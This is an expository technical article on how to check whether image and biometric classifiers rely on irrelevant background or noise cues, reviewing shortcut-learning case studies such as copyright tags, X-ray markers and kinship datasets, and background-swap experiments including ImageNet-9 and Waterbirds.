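# Feature checks and plausibility tests for classifiers that rely on background or noise

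## What a feature check is and when a background cue is a fault

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as whether a photograph shows the passport's holder or someone else, or whether a recording comes from a living speaker or a loudspeaker. Most classifiers now learn from examples. Developers collect inputs, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and adjust the program, or model, until its answers agree with the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of an input the model should use. If nearly all the genuine photographs in the collection show a grey wall behind the face, the model can match the labels about as well by using the wall as by using the face, and the developers may never notice. A feature check examines which parts or properties of the input a trained model uses for its decisions.

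*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) reported a proposal to include such checks in the certification of biometric products. The paper grew out of a workshop that three German organisations held in October 2021: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of the TÜV inspection companies, and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The proposal takes up only a couple of sentences in the summary of the tenth talk, and readers need a few biometric terms to see where it fits.

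A biometric system recognises people by traits such as the face, fingerprint or voice. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares a fresh sample with a stored one. This is called speaker verification when the samples are voices. The comparison gives a similarity score, and the system accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. A false acceptance lets an impostor in, and a false rejection turns the rightful person away. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so researchers often compare systems by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally frequent, with a lower EER indicating a better system.

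Verification alone doesn't stop someone from holding up a photograph of the right person. Presentation attack detection addresses this by deciding whether the sensor has a live person in front of it or a fake such as a photo, a mask or a replayed recording. A face morph is an image blended from two people's faces so that both can pass as its owner. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of two people travelling on one passport. The threat arises where applicants may submit their own photos and nobody knows the file's history. Morph detectors also make two kinds of error, which NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2020) lists as the morph miss rate and the false detection rate, and an equal error rate follows from them in the same way.

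The speaker at the workshop argued that existing certification schemes for biometrics already set values for false acceptance and call for countermeasures against fakes. A product can meet all of these requirements and still be open to attack through its machine-learning model, so the speaker listed several candidate requirements to close the gap. One was adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to force a wrong answer. Another concerned model stealing, where an attacker rebuilds the model and studies the copy in private to prepare attacks on the original. The speaker also listed feature checks, described as "plausibility checks to avoid the influence of non-relevant features", and gave background and noise as examples of such features.

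The summary gives no method for finding the features, no metric for their influence and no threshold at which that influence becomes too large. Berghoff and colleagues say in a footnote that the talk summaries reflect the opinions of the speakers, not necessarily those of all the authors or the organisers, so it would be wrong to cite the passage as a BSI requirement. In the paper's readiness matrix, a rough scoring of what auditors can already audit, interpretability is among the aspects where most of the work remains.

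### A measurement and a judgement

The proposal treats two tasks as one, though they need different people and different evidence. The first, a feature check, measures which features a model uses. For example, an examiner might replace the background in a thousand photographs and find that the model changes its answer on 300 of them. The second, a plausibility test, is needed to decide whether that reliance on the background is a fault, because further measurement of the model can't settle the question. In this test, a person judges, or a rule determines, whether the task justifies using the features found. Somebody must first have stated what the task does justify.

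In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) use photographs of landbirds and waterbirds to show that whether a background cue is a fault depends on the task. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, which is an irrelevant cue if the task is to sort the birds by their own characteristics. If the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's shape becomes the distraction. In biometrics, the international rules for passport photographs prescribe a uniform background, so software that checks whether a photo meets the rules has to use the background, but software that compares the face with a traveller's has no such reason to use it.

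Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation between an input feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Researchers also use the term "Clever Hans effect", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

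A rival definition puts the weight on what happens after training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks:

P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core)

In use the two sides are equal, and the spurious part adds nothing. A predictor that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

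The definitions give different answers for the birds. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so the background stays informative in use, and a model may rely on it under the second definition but not under the first, if the task is to recognise the bird. The difference matters less in biometrics, because the people the system has to stop can choose their surroundings, which makes the background poor evidence even if the correlation holds for everyone else. For example, most honest customers may call their bank from a quiet room, but an impostor can find a quiet room too.

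In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers for the reasons researchers give when they call a correlation spurious. Researchers said that the correlation would not generalise to new data in 126 papers (44%), that it was irrelevant to the task in 104 (36%), that it could do harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53. A paper could count under more than one reason. Only 12 used the causal definition from statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer or user intends. They single out computer vision, where researchers commonly assume that the foreground matters and the background doesn't, without defining relevance.

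A certifier therefore needs the list of justified features before the measurement. Otherwise, the manufacturer and the assessor can each find a reason afterwards to call the same result harmless or damning.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. If they split one collection at random, both parts share the collection's peculiarities. Pathak and colleagues point out that such a split masks the shortcut.

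Suppose a company trains a detector to tell live faces from fakes, with both classes equally common. Its staff photographed most live faces in front of a grey office wall and most fakes in front of a white laboratory wall, so the background matches the label in 98% of the images. A model that uses only the wall is right in 98% of both the training and the held-out images. When the company installs the detector in places where the wall is unrelated to whether the face is live, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance.

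A second model uses only the face and is right 90% of the time, whatever the wall. It scores eight points below the wall model on the held-out test but forty points above it in use, so a developer who chooses by test score will choose the model that does worse in use. Training also tends to favor the wall cue. Steinmann and colleagues report that models tend to learn the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, as they are here.

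The held-out test does contain the evidence, in a sense. About 20 of the 1,000 test images break the pattern, and the wall model gets all of them wrong, while the face model gets about 18 right. An assessor who scored those 20 separately would see accuracies of 0% and 90%. But the assessor would have to know to separate the images by wall, and 20 images have little effect on an average over 1,000. If the match were 100%, no images would break the pattern, and no amount of held-out data from the same source could distinguish the two models.

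Accuracy can also fall below 50%. If the pairing reversed in use, with fakes now mostly in front of grey walls, the wall model would be right 2% of the time. If a laboratory measures a false acceptance rate or an EER on images with the original pairing, those figures will also make the model look better than it is.

### When noise is the evidence

The 2022 talk listed noise, along with background, as an example of a non-relevant feature. That is usually fair for recognising a person, but noise can be relevant for detecting morphs.

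Every camera sensor leaves a faint pattern in its images because its pixels don't all respond to light equally. *Fusion-based Few-Shot Morphing Attack Detection and Fingerprinting* (2022) describes this pattern as relatively stable over the sensor's lifetime and treats it as a kind of fingerprint. To extract it, one runs the image through a denoising filter and examines the residual noise, which is what the filter removed. Blending two photographs into a morph disturbs this noise. *Morph Detection Enhanced by Structured Group Sparsity* (2021) cites earlier work in which morphs and genuine images differed in the frequency spectrum of the sensor pattern, and several detectors have used residual noise since then.

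*R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) uses the output of a Laplacian filter as its residue, rather than the sensor's fingerprint. The filter picks out abrupt changes in brightness, such as those that blending leaves along its seams. The system cuts the filtered image into small patches, computes the mean, variance and energy of each, and uses these numbers to steer a large pre-trained vision model whose weights stay fixed. The full system reached an EER of 4.94% on the development data. Removing the residual branch raised the EER to 15.78%, but that version also lacked the trainable adapters. A version that kept the residue and dropped only the adapters reached 6.12%, so most of the gap seems to come from the residue.

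A feature check with the rule "noise is irrelevant" would fail this detector, which is designed to use noise. A rule that allowed a morph detector to use any noise would be no better. A morph has been through image-editing software and a genuine photo often hasn't, so the residue could also hold traces of resizing or file compression that have nothing to do with blending. Ramachandra tested on datasets that weren't used in training, which is stricter than using a random split. However, the morphs in all four datasets came from the same seven techniques, so they could share a trace of the production process. Whether they do is unknown, and the paper leaves a study of which image regions the model uses to future work. A usable statement of the task would have to specify which noise counts, allowing traces of blending but excluding traces of how the laboratory saved its files.

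In voice recordings, the hum of a particular microphone is not evidence of who is speaking, but a detector of replayed recordings can reasonably use the traces that a loudspeaker leaves. Image backgrounds can also be legitimately useful, for instance when a model uses them to correct for lighting.

### Shortcuts and ordinary sensitivity

A model can also fail under new conditions without relying on a shortcut. When Ramachandra added noise to the test images, the EER rose from 4.00% on clean images to 8.93% at a mild level, 20.49% at a strong one and 28.53% at the strongest. Heavy blur raised it to 27.25%. This is probably because the detector needs fine detail, which noise and blur destroy. A higher error rate under added noise is therefore not enough to show that the model had been treating noise as a sign of the class.

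Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They compare a training environment with a test environment and look at features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the environments. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels. Write p for probabilities in training, q for probabilities in use, z for the feature and y for the label. For a feature with a few separate values, correlation shift is

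½ Σ_z √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

In the wall example, each wall is behind half the images both in training and in use, so the square root in the formula is ½. For each wall, the label probabilities change from 98% and 2% to 50% and 50%, a total change of 0.96. The formula gives a correlation shift of 0.48, which matches the 48 percentage points of accuracy that the wall model loses. Diversity shift is zero because there are no new walls. If the company instead installed the detector in front of a brick wall that never occurred in training, correlation shift would be zero and diversity shift would be one, its maximum.

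The face model might also make errors when the background is a brick wall, but that would be ordinary sensitivity. The sign of a shortcut is that the model's answers follow the cue according to its pairing in the training data. The wall model labels a live face "fake" when the white wall is behind it, and a fake "live" when the grey wall is behind it. A rise in errors is weaker evidence, even if the errors are lopsided, because noise can push all scores in one direction without any such pairing. The two problems also need different repairs. More varied training images help a detector that was never trained on brick walls, but adding more images with the old pairing would not change the wall model's reliance on the wall.

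Researchers have several ways to find out which features a model uses. The most direct is an intervention, which changes one property of the input and keeps the rest fixed, such as by putting a new background behind the same face or trimming the silence before the same sentence. Attribution methods leave the input unchanged and score how much each part contributes to the output. The scores can be drawn over an image as a heatmap, and the fraction that falls inside a chosen region, such as the face, is the relevance share. Both approaches work best when somebody already suspects a cue, so other methods search whole datasets for patterns that nobody has named. To find out how often the checks themselves fail, researchers plant a cue in the training data and see whether the check, or the person looking at its output, finds it.

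## Case reports of classifiers that used the background

Researchers have found shortcuts in several well-known classifiers and datasets, usually one at a time. In some reports, altering a cue changed a trained model's answer, which shows that the model uses the cue. Others show only that a dataset contains a cue strong enough to solve the task, which makes a shortcut likely but doesn't show that a particular model uses it.

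### Copyright tags, water and sky

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs for recognising 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in eight overlapping areas of the image. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The network's average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking pictures of a given object above the rest) was 12 points higher over all 20 classes, but on horses the two models were almost level, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher classifier.

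Lapuschkin and colleagues found the explanation using heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a model's output back through its layers to divide it among the input pixels. The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, but the Fisher classifier's was mostly on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the tags for many years.

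Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher classifier classified it as a horse. The tag can't account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse images had no tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings.

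The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky. These cues are less absurd than the tag because, as with the waterbirds, the background stays informative when the classifier is in use, but a classifier that relies on the water will fail on a boat in dry dock.

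Two things seem to have led the Fisher classifier to rely on the tag. The benchmark was small and not very varied, and the classifier handles each area of the image as a separate set of inputs, so it can easily learn a simple cue that always appears in the same corner. The network, by contrast, had been trained on many ImageNet pictures of horses, but it had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so the developers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only when they used a program to group the heatmaps by similarity. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

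### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The early medical cases concern chest X-rays. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from American hospitals and found that the networks often did worse on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A network could also identify an image's hospital system almost without error. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so identifying the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis. The metal markers that staff place in the corner of an X-ray can help to identify the hospital. A printed "portable" label can also help to predict the diagnosis, since staff use portable machines for patients too ill to be moved.

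DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described the same problem in COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took the positive images from one source and most of the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, including the text and markers at the edge of the image, was therefore correlated with the label, and the detectors performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

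### Kinship, gender and identity

Kinship verification is the biometric task of deciding from two face images whether the people are closely related. Many researchers tested their methods on KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, two datasets that pair public figures with their parents or children. Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) pointed out in *Comments on the "Kinship Face in the Wild" Data Sets* that in most of the related pairs both faces came from the same photograph, and such faces tend to share lighting and colours. They scored each pair by the distance between the two images' average colours, leaving out brightness. This score needs no training and no facial features, yet it performed about as well as the state of the art. They advised researchers not to use the datasets without a compelling reason.

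Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, trained a network to detect the cue itself, which is whether two faces came from the same photograph. They collected 24,827 group photographs using search terms such as "business meeting", so that the people shown were unlikely to be related. They then used the network's answers as guesses about kinship on five datasets. All figures are accuracies in percent.

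| Dataset | Same-photo detector | Published kinship models (mean) | Best published model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 67.2 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 67.2 | 74.9 | none given |

Although the detector had learned nothing about kinship, it scored higher than people on all four datasets that have a human score. Dawson and colleagues think it likely that the published networks mainly use the same-photo cue. This is an inference, because the experiment measured how well that cue predicts the datasets' kinship labels and did not alter the input to any published kinship model. The best models score well above the detector on every dataset. Their lead could come from real family resemblance or from other unwanted cues,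 such as age and ancestry.

*Kinship Verification Based on Cross-Generation Feature Interaction Learning* (2021) still tested on both datasets, while noting that the pairs in KinFaceW-II come from the same photos. *KFC* (2023) kept the datasets as 0.62% of a larger collection, arguing that real users will also submit faces cropped from one photograph. Whether this is plausible depends on the use. Someone sorting a family album may well have such crops, though friends also appear in photographs together. A search for a lost child would normally compare separate pictures, so the cue would be missing.

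Mascara was an irrelevant cue in work on predicting gender from the iris. Several groups had reported that a classifier could tell men from women by iris texture, with accuracies of up to 97%. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) labelled a public dataset of 3,000 near-infrared eye images for visible makeup and found it in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. Mascara makes the lashes thicker and darker, and the software that cuts out the iris often leaves some lashes in. A threshold on average brightness could separate men from women with makeup more than 60% of the time. For women without makeup, a similar threshold was right only about 50% of the time, which is chance.

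Kuehlkamp and colleagues also gave a network only the mask, a black-and-white outline of where lids and lashes cover the iris. Without any iris texture, it reached about 60% accuracy, close to the results on the iris images themselves. Besides makeup, another reason for the high figures in the literature was that some earlier studies tested on people who were also in the training data. Average accuracy was 77% on an older version of the dataset that allowed this overlap, and 61% on the version that didn't.

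*Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, 2018) is a follow-up study on 6,240 images. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer masked the parts of the iris image that lids and lashes are likely to cover, and trained a new classifier for each size of mask. Accuracy fell from 64.2% without a mask to 53.4% when only the pixels that are almost never covered remained. Part of the fall might have come from the smaller visible area rather than the loss of the lashes, so they also compared a region that is mostly iris with a region of similar area that is mostly not. The region outside the iris gave better results. Because they retrained the classifier each time, their results show where the images hold information about gender, but not which pixels any earlier classifier had used. Very little of that information seems to be in the iris, which counts against the claim that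 the iris itself reveals gender. Work on the task has continued, and *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (2025) surveys the methods.

There is stronger evidence that trained models use the background in person re-identification, the task of finding a person seen by one surveillance camera in images from other cameras. A system ranks the stored images by similarity, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the highest-ranked image shows the right person. In *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the standard datasets CUHK03 and Market-1501 combined, then replaced the background in the test images without changing the people. On CUHK03, top-1 accuracy fell by 10.3% when the new background was a uniform colour and by 28.4% when it was a random picture.

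Two further results show that the fall can't be explained only by ordinary sensitivity to strange-looking images. When Tian and colleagues blanked out the people and left only the backgrounds, the same network still found the right person in 5.3% of searches, well above chance. A second network, trained only on backgrounds, reached 25.9% on the original images. Backgrounds help identify people in these datasets because the images come from only a few cameras, two for CUHK03 and six for Market-1501, so a person tends to appear in front of similar scenery each time. A model that uses the scenery therefore scores better when tested on the same dataset, which is why the standard benchmarks had not revealed the problem. Training on random backgrounds made the results consistent across the original and altered images, but lowered performance on the original test sets by 2% to 3%.

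The later system *SBSGAN* generates images with suppressed backgrounds because re-identification suffers when the training and test scenes differ a lot. Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2025), in *Background Matters Too*, still count suppressing background noise among the field's core challenges.

### A fault in a shared base model

In the horse case, earlier training on a large collection seems to have protected the network from the copyright tag, but earlier training can also cause this kind of fault. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined models that learn without task labels, such as by matching pictures to their captions. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, but the figures that follow are from the preprint.

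Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar images should get similar numbers. Developers with few labelled examples often use a trained model of this kind as a base and train only a small classifier on top. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with PubMedCLIP, a base model for medical images, on a COVID-19 task like the one DeGrave and colleagues had criticised. All 342 positive X-rays and 193 of the negative ones came from a single collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another 2,597 negatives came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

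The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative images. It classified every NIH image correctly, but 75.2% of the GitHub images. It labeled 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub images as positive, though this figure is rough because it represents 10 of only 25 images.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined the base model without the COVID-19 classifier. They used BiLRP, an extension of the method behind the horse heatmaps. It takes two images that the base model represents as similar and scores how much each pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to the similarity. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images. Heatmaps for the finished classifier were consistent with this, showing that annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. These annotations were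 fairly uniform across the NIH images. The COVID-negative GitHub images had different annotations, which did not count as evidence against COVID-19 in the same way, and the classifier often labelled them positive.

The classifier's formula shows how the fault gets from one model to the other. Write Φ(x) for the representation of a new X-ray x, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the training X-rays. The score is

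f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

The angle brackets stand for the base model's measure of similarity. Training on the COVID-19 data determines only the weights αᵢ and the constant θ, so every score is a weighted sum of similarities to known X-rays. The classifier has access to the image only through Φ, so if those similarities come from printed text, the score does too. The same is true of any classifier built on Φ, whatever its task.

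Classifiers that share a base model won't necessarily make the same errors. In principle, a classifier's weights can cancel out the text in the images if the training data include enough images in which the text and the label disagree. Small datasets from a few sources often lack such images, and these are the datasets for which people turn to a base model. If the base model has dropped a feature that the task needs, however, no choice of weights can recover it.

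PubMedCLIP is a specialised version of CLIP, a general OpenAI model trained to match images from the internet to their accompanying text. Text inside an image often helps with that matching, so the training favors models that use it. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text back to CLIP and calls such base models a "single point of failure".

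Kauffmann and colleagues separated the effect of the base model from that of the data by training classifiers for eight types of truck on several base models, using the same photographs each time. Some of the photographs of garbage trucks had a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP, a base model that emphasises text. Accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 74.5% with SimCLR and stayed at 80.2% with BarlowTwins. After the researchers removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that respond most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logos.

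SimCLR and BarlowTwins had trouble with fish instead. They are trained to match two different crops of the same picture, and when an angler holds up a catch, the person in the middle is enough to make the match. On a selection of images that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins. This evidence is weaker than the truck result because the selection may be harder, and a model trained with labels also lost two points on it.

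If a developer built a classifier on CLIP, an audit of the developer's own training data would not have revealed that CLIP reads text in images. The same may be true of face or voice products built on someone else's base model. A feature check would therefore have to examine the finished system, including the base model.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied detectors for manufacturing defects. These are trained only on pictures of faultless products and flag images that look too different. The simplest one compares a new image pixel by pixel with the training images and flags it if its distance from even the nearest ones is large. On five product categories, it reached an average F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed defects and no false alarms. Heatmaps showed that much of the distance came from the defects, but part came from fine-grained noise in the background.

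The researchers then shrank the test images with a better method that smooths away such noise. The detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Without the noise, every image was closer to the training images, and many defective products no longer reached the alarm threshold. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur step in front of the simple detector largely solved the problem, as its score was then 0.94 with the original shrinking method and 0.93 with the better one.

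Kauffmann and colleagues also call this a Clever Hans effect, but the name fits less well here. The printed text marked the infected patients, whereas the noise raised the scores of defective and sound products alike, and the threshold was set with the noise included. A new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The practical lesson for an assessor is the same, because a harmless change in image processing had caused the detector to miss a quarter of the defects.

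### Why the cases give no rate

Counting such reports cannot show how common shortcuts are. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the effect as widespread in unsupervised learning, but they chose the models and tasks, and they kept only the five of fifteen product categories in the defect dataset where the simple detector had done well. Dawson and colleagues found the same-photo cue in all five kinship datasets they tested, but other researchers had already warned of problems in that field. A group that examines a classifier and finds nothing wrong has little to publish, so the literature reports many faults but rarely how many classifiers people checked to find them.

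The cases also give no reason to think that classifiers without reported faults are sound. The copyright tags went unnoticed for years in one of the most heavily used benchmarks in computer vision, and researchers missed the blue padding even though they were looking for that kind of fault. To estimate how often classifiers rely on the background, researchers would need to sample classifiers regardless of whether they suspected a fault, run the same check on each, and publish all the results, including those that found no problem.

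## Experiments that change the background of an image

In the horse case, researchers removed a copyright tag from a photograph, and the classifier's answer changed. The background-swap test applies the same idea to a whole test set and measures how much a classifier relies on the background. Experiments that alter sound use the same approach.

### How the test works

The examiner starts with labelled photographs and marks the pixels in each one that belong to the subject, such as a face or a bird. Software does most of this segmentation, but people need to check the outlines because an inaccurate outline leaves some of the old background attached.

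The examiner then makes several versions of every photograph. One shows the subject alone on black. Another shows the background alone, with the hole filled in. Two further versions are composites, in which the subject sits on a background from a different photograph. For the same-class composite, the examiner takes the background from a photograph with the same label. For the random composite, the examiner ignores the label when choosing the background. The model stays unchanged throughout, and the examiner compares its accuracy on the different versions. The main result is the background gap:

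background gap = accuracy on same-class composites − accuracy on random composites

Both arms have to be composites because pasting leaves traces such as rough edges, wrong shadows and mismatched lighting. With these traces in both arms, their effects should largely cancel out. If the examiner compared random composites with the original photographs, the result would reflect both the loss of the background cue and the damage from editing.

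In the earlier example of two live-face detectors, the wall matches the label in 98% of the images. This rate is unchanged in same-class composites, so the wall model is right 98% of the time on those and 50% of the time on random composites, a gap of 48 points. The face model is right 90% of the time on both kinds of composite, so its gap is zero. If the pasting damaged the faces and lowered its accuracy by five points, it would score 85% on both and the gap would still be zero.

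In the background-only version, accuracy above chance shows that the model can predict the label from the background alone, but it may still ignore the background when the subject is present.

### The ImageNet-9 experiment

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of the test with ImageNet-9, a dataset that sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. It has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. The researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the subjects from their backgrounds, and removed badly cut test images by hand. For one of the background-only versions, they cut out the whole rectangle around the subject and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture.

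Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain much information about the class. To find out whether ordinary networks use this information, Xiao and colleagues measured the background gap for ten networks trained on normal photographs. The gap was 13 to 22 points for the five trained only on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for the five trained on all of ImageNet.

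The results for ResNet-50, a common network design, show why same-class composites are necessary. The version trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on same-class composites and 76.3% on random composites. The version trained on the nine classes scored 96.3%, 89.9% and 75.6%. Both versions lost about 20 points between the originals and the random composites, but the ImageNet version's loss came mostly from the editing and the other's mostly from the misleading background. The background gap, which is the drop from same-class to random composites, was 6.0 points for the ImageNet version and 14.3 points for the other.

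Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet helps. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and quadrupling the data from the same classes hardly changed it.

They also searched for the worst background for each subject. For 87.5% of the subjects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the subject's. This figure describes what an attacker could achieve by choosing the background freely, and it would tend to rise with the number of backgrounds tried, so it doesn't estimate the ordinary error rate. Some backgrounds worked on many subjects, and the most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect subjects as insects.

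Xiao and colleagues also estimate that standard models need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted images that the model classified correctly in the original but incorrectly after the background was replaced with a random one. This figure needs more caution because the comparison has no control that uses backgrounds from the same class, so some of the 35% must be due to damage from the editing. The drops in performance that Tian and colleagues measured in person re-identification have the same problem, but their tests on backgrounds alone don't.

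The more accurate ImageNet-trained networks tended to do better both on composites and on backgrounds alone. The background gap tended to shrink as accuracy rose, but a network with a good benchmark score may still use the background.

### Vision-language models

Many newer image classifiers build on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a method for training such models and compares it on ImageNet-9 with two established methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP. All three image encoders have the same architecture and training data. With each encoder held fixed, a simple classifier on top of it learned the nine classes from original photographs.

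The paper reports how many percentage points each model's performance drops relative to the original photographs. LeVLJEPA has the smallest drop in both conditions. The background gap is the difference between the two drops.

| Model | Fall from originals to same-class composites | Background gap | Total fall to random composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 13.9 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
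| ResNet-50, trained on nine classes | 6.4 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 11.26 | 17.21 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 12.10 | 18.67 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 11.06 | 18.09 |

SigLIP's background gap is 0.2 points smaller than LeVLJEPA's, a difference of about eight of the 4,050 test images, so the two are effectively level. LeVLJEPA handles composites of any kind better than SigLIP, which is useful but doesn't mean that it relies less on the background. The 2026 encoders also have a larger gap than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 of 2020. Their classifiers learned from different data, so this doesn't prove that the newer encoders are worse, but they clearly still rely on the background.

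Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used a stricter control. They tested two versions of CLIP and a SigLIP model, all from 2021 to 2023, on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. They made four composites for each test bird, 23,176 in total, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. Some swaps changed the scene from land to water or the reverse, while the control swaps replaced it with another scene of the same type. The researchers then measured how much each swap changed the margin, the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the alternative.

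Changing the scene between land and water moved the margin 1.67 times as far as a control swap within the same scene type for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times for the other CLIP version and 1.39 times for SigLIP. A control swap, such as one lake for another, therefore produced 60% to 72% as much movement as a change of scene type. Without this control, an examiner would attribute all of the movement to the change between land and water. SigLIP missed the ratio of 1.5 that Sahoo and colleagues had set as their criterion in this test. They also warn that differences between scenes and traces of the pasting limit what one can conclude about causes.

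The direction of the accuracy changes is stronger evidence. In all 12 comparisons, moving birds from an unusual background to their usual one raised accuracy, and moving them the other way lowered it. Damage from pasting alone would probably not produce such a consistent pattern.

The background also affected which pictures the model classified. Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold on the margin so that the model classified about 80% of the pictures and left the rest unclassified. For the group of birds classified least often, the rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. A different confidence score cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among classified pictures by about two points. On a second dataset, the same change of score had smaller benefits and larger drawbacks. A biometric system that requests a new photo when its confidence is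 low could likewise reject people's photos because of where they are standing. An accuracy figure for accepted photos would not reveal this fault.

Models that answer questions about images can be tested the opposite way, by changing the subject and keeping the background. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test that asked whether a named object was present in images generated with Google's Gemini 3, where a different object had replaced it. The right answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, answered yes in 63% of cases. Among models from 2025, the rate was 50% for Gemma-3-12B, 37% for InternVL3-8B and between 27% and 35% for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, of which the smallest did best. Some of these answers may come from a general tendency to say yes, so the rates probably overstate the scene's influence, but they do show that these models often don't check the object itself.

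### Frequencies, file formats and image size

Noise covers the whole picture, so an examiner can't cut it out like a background but can change the picture's frequencies instead. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail, including much of the sensor noise. To test one band, the examiner converts the picture into its frequencies, sets that band to zero, converts the result back and measures accuracy again. JPEG compression is a rougher intervention of the same kind, since it mostly discards fine detail, but it also adds artefacts. As with added noise, a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model was using an irrelevant cue.

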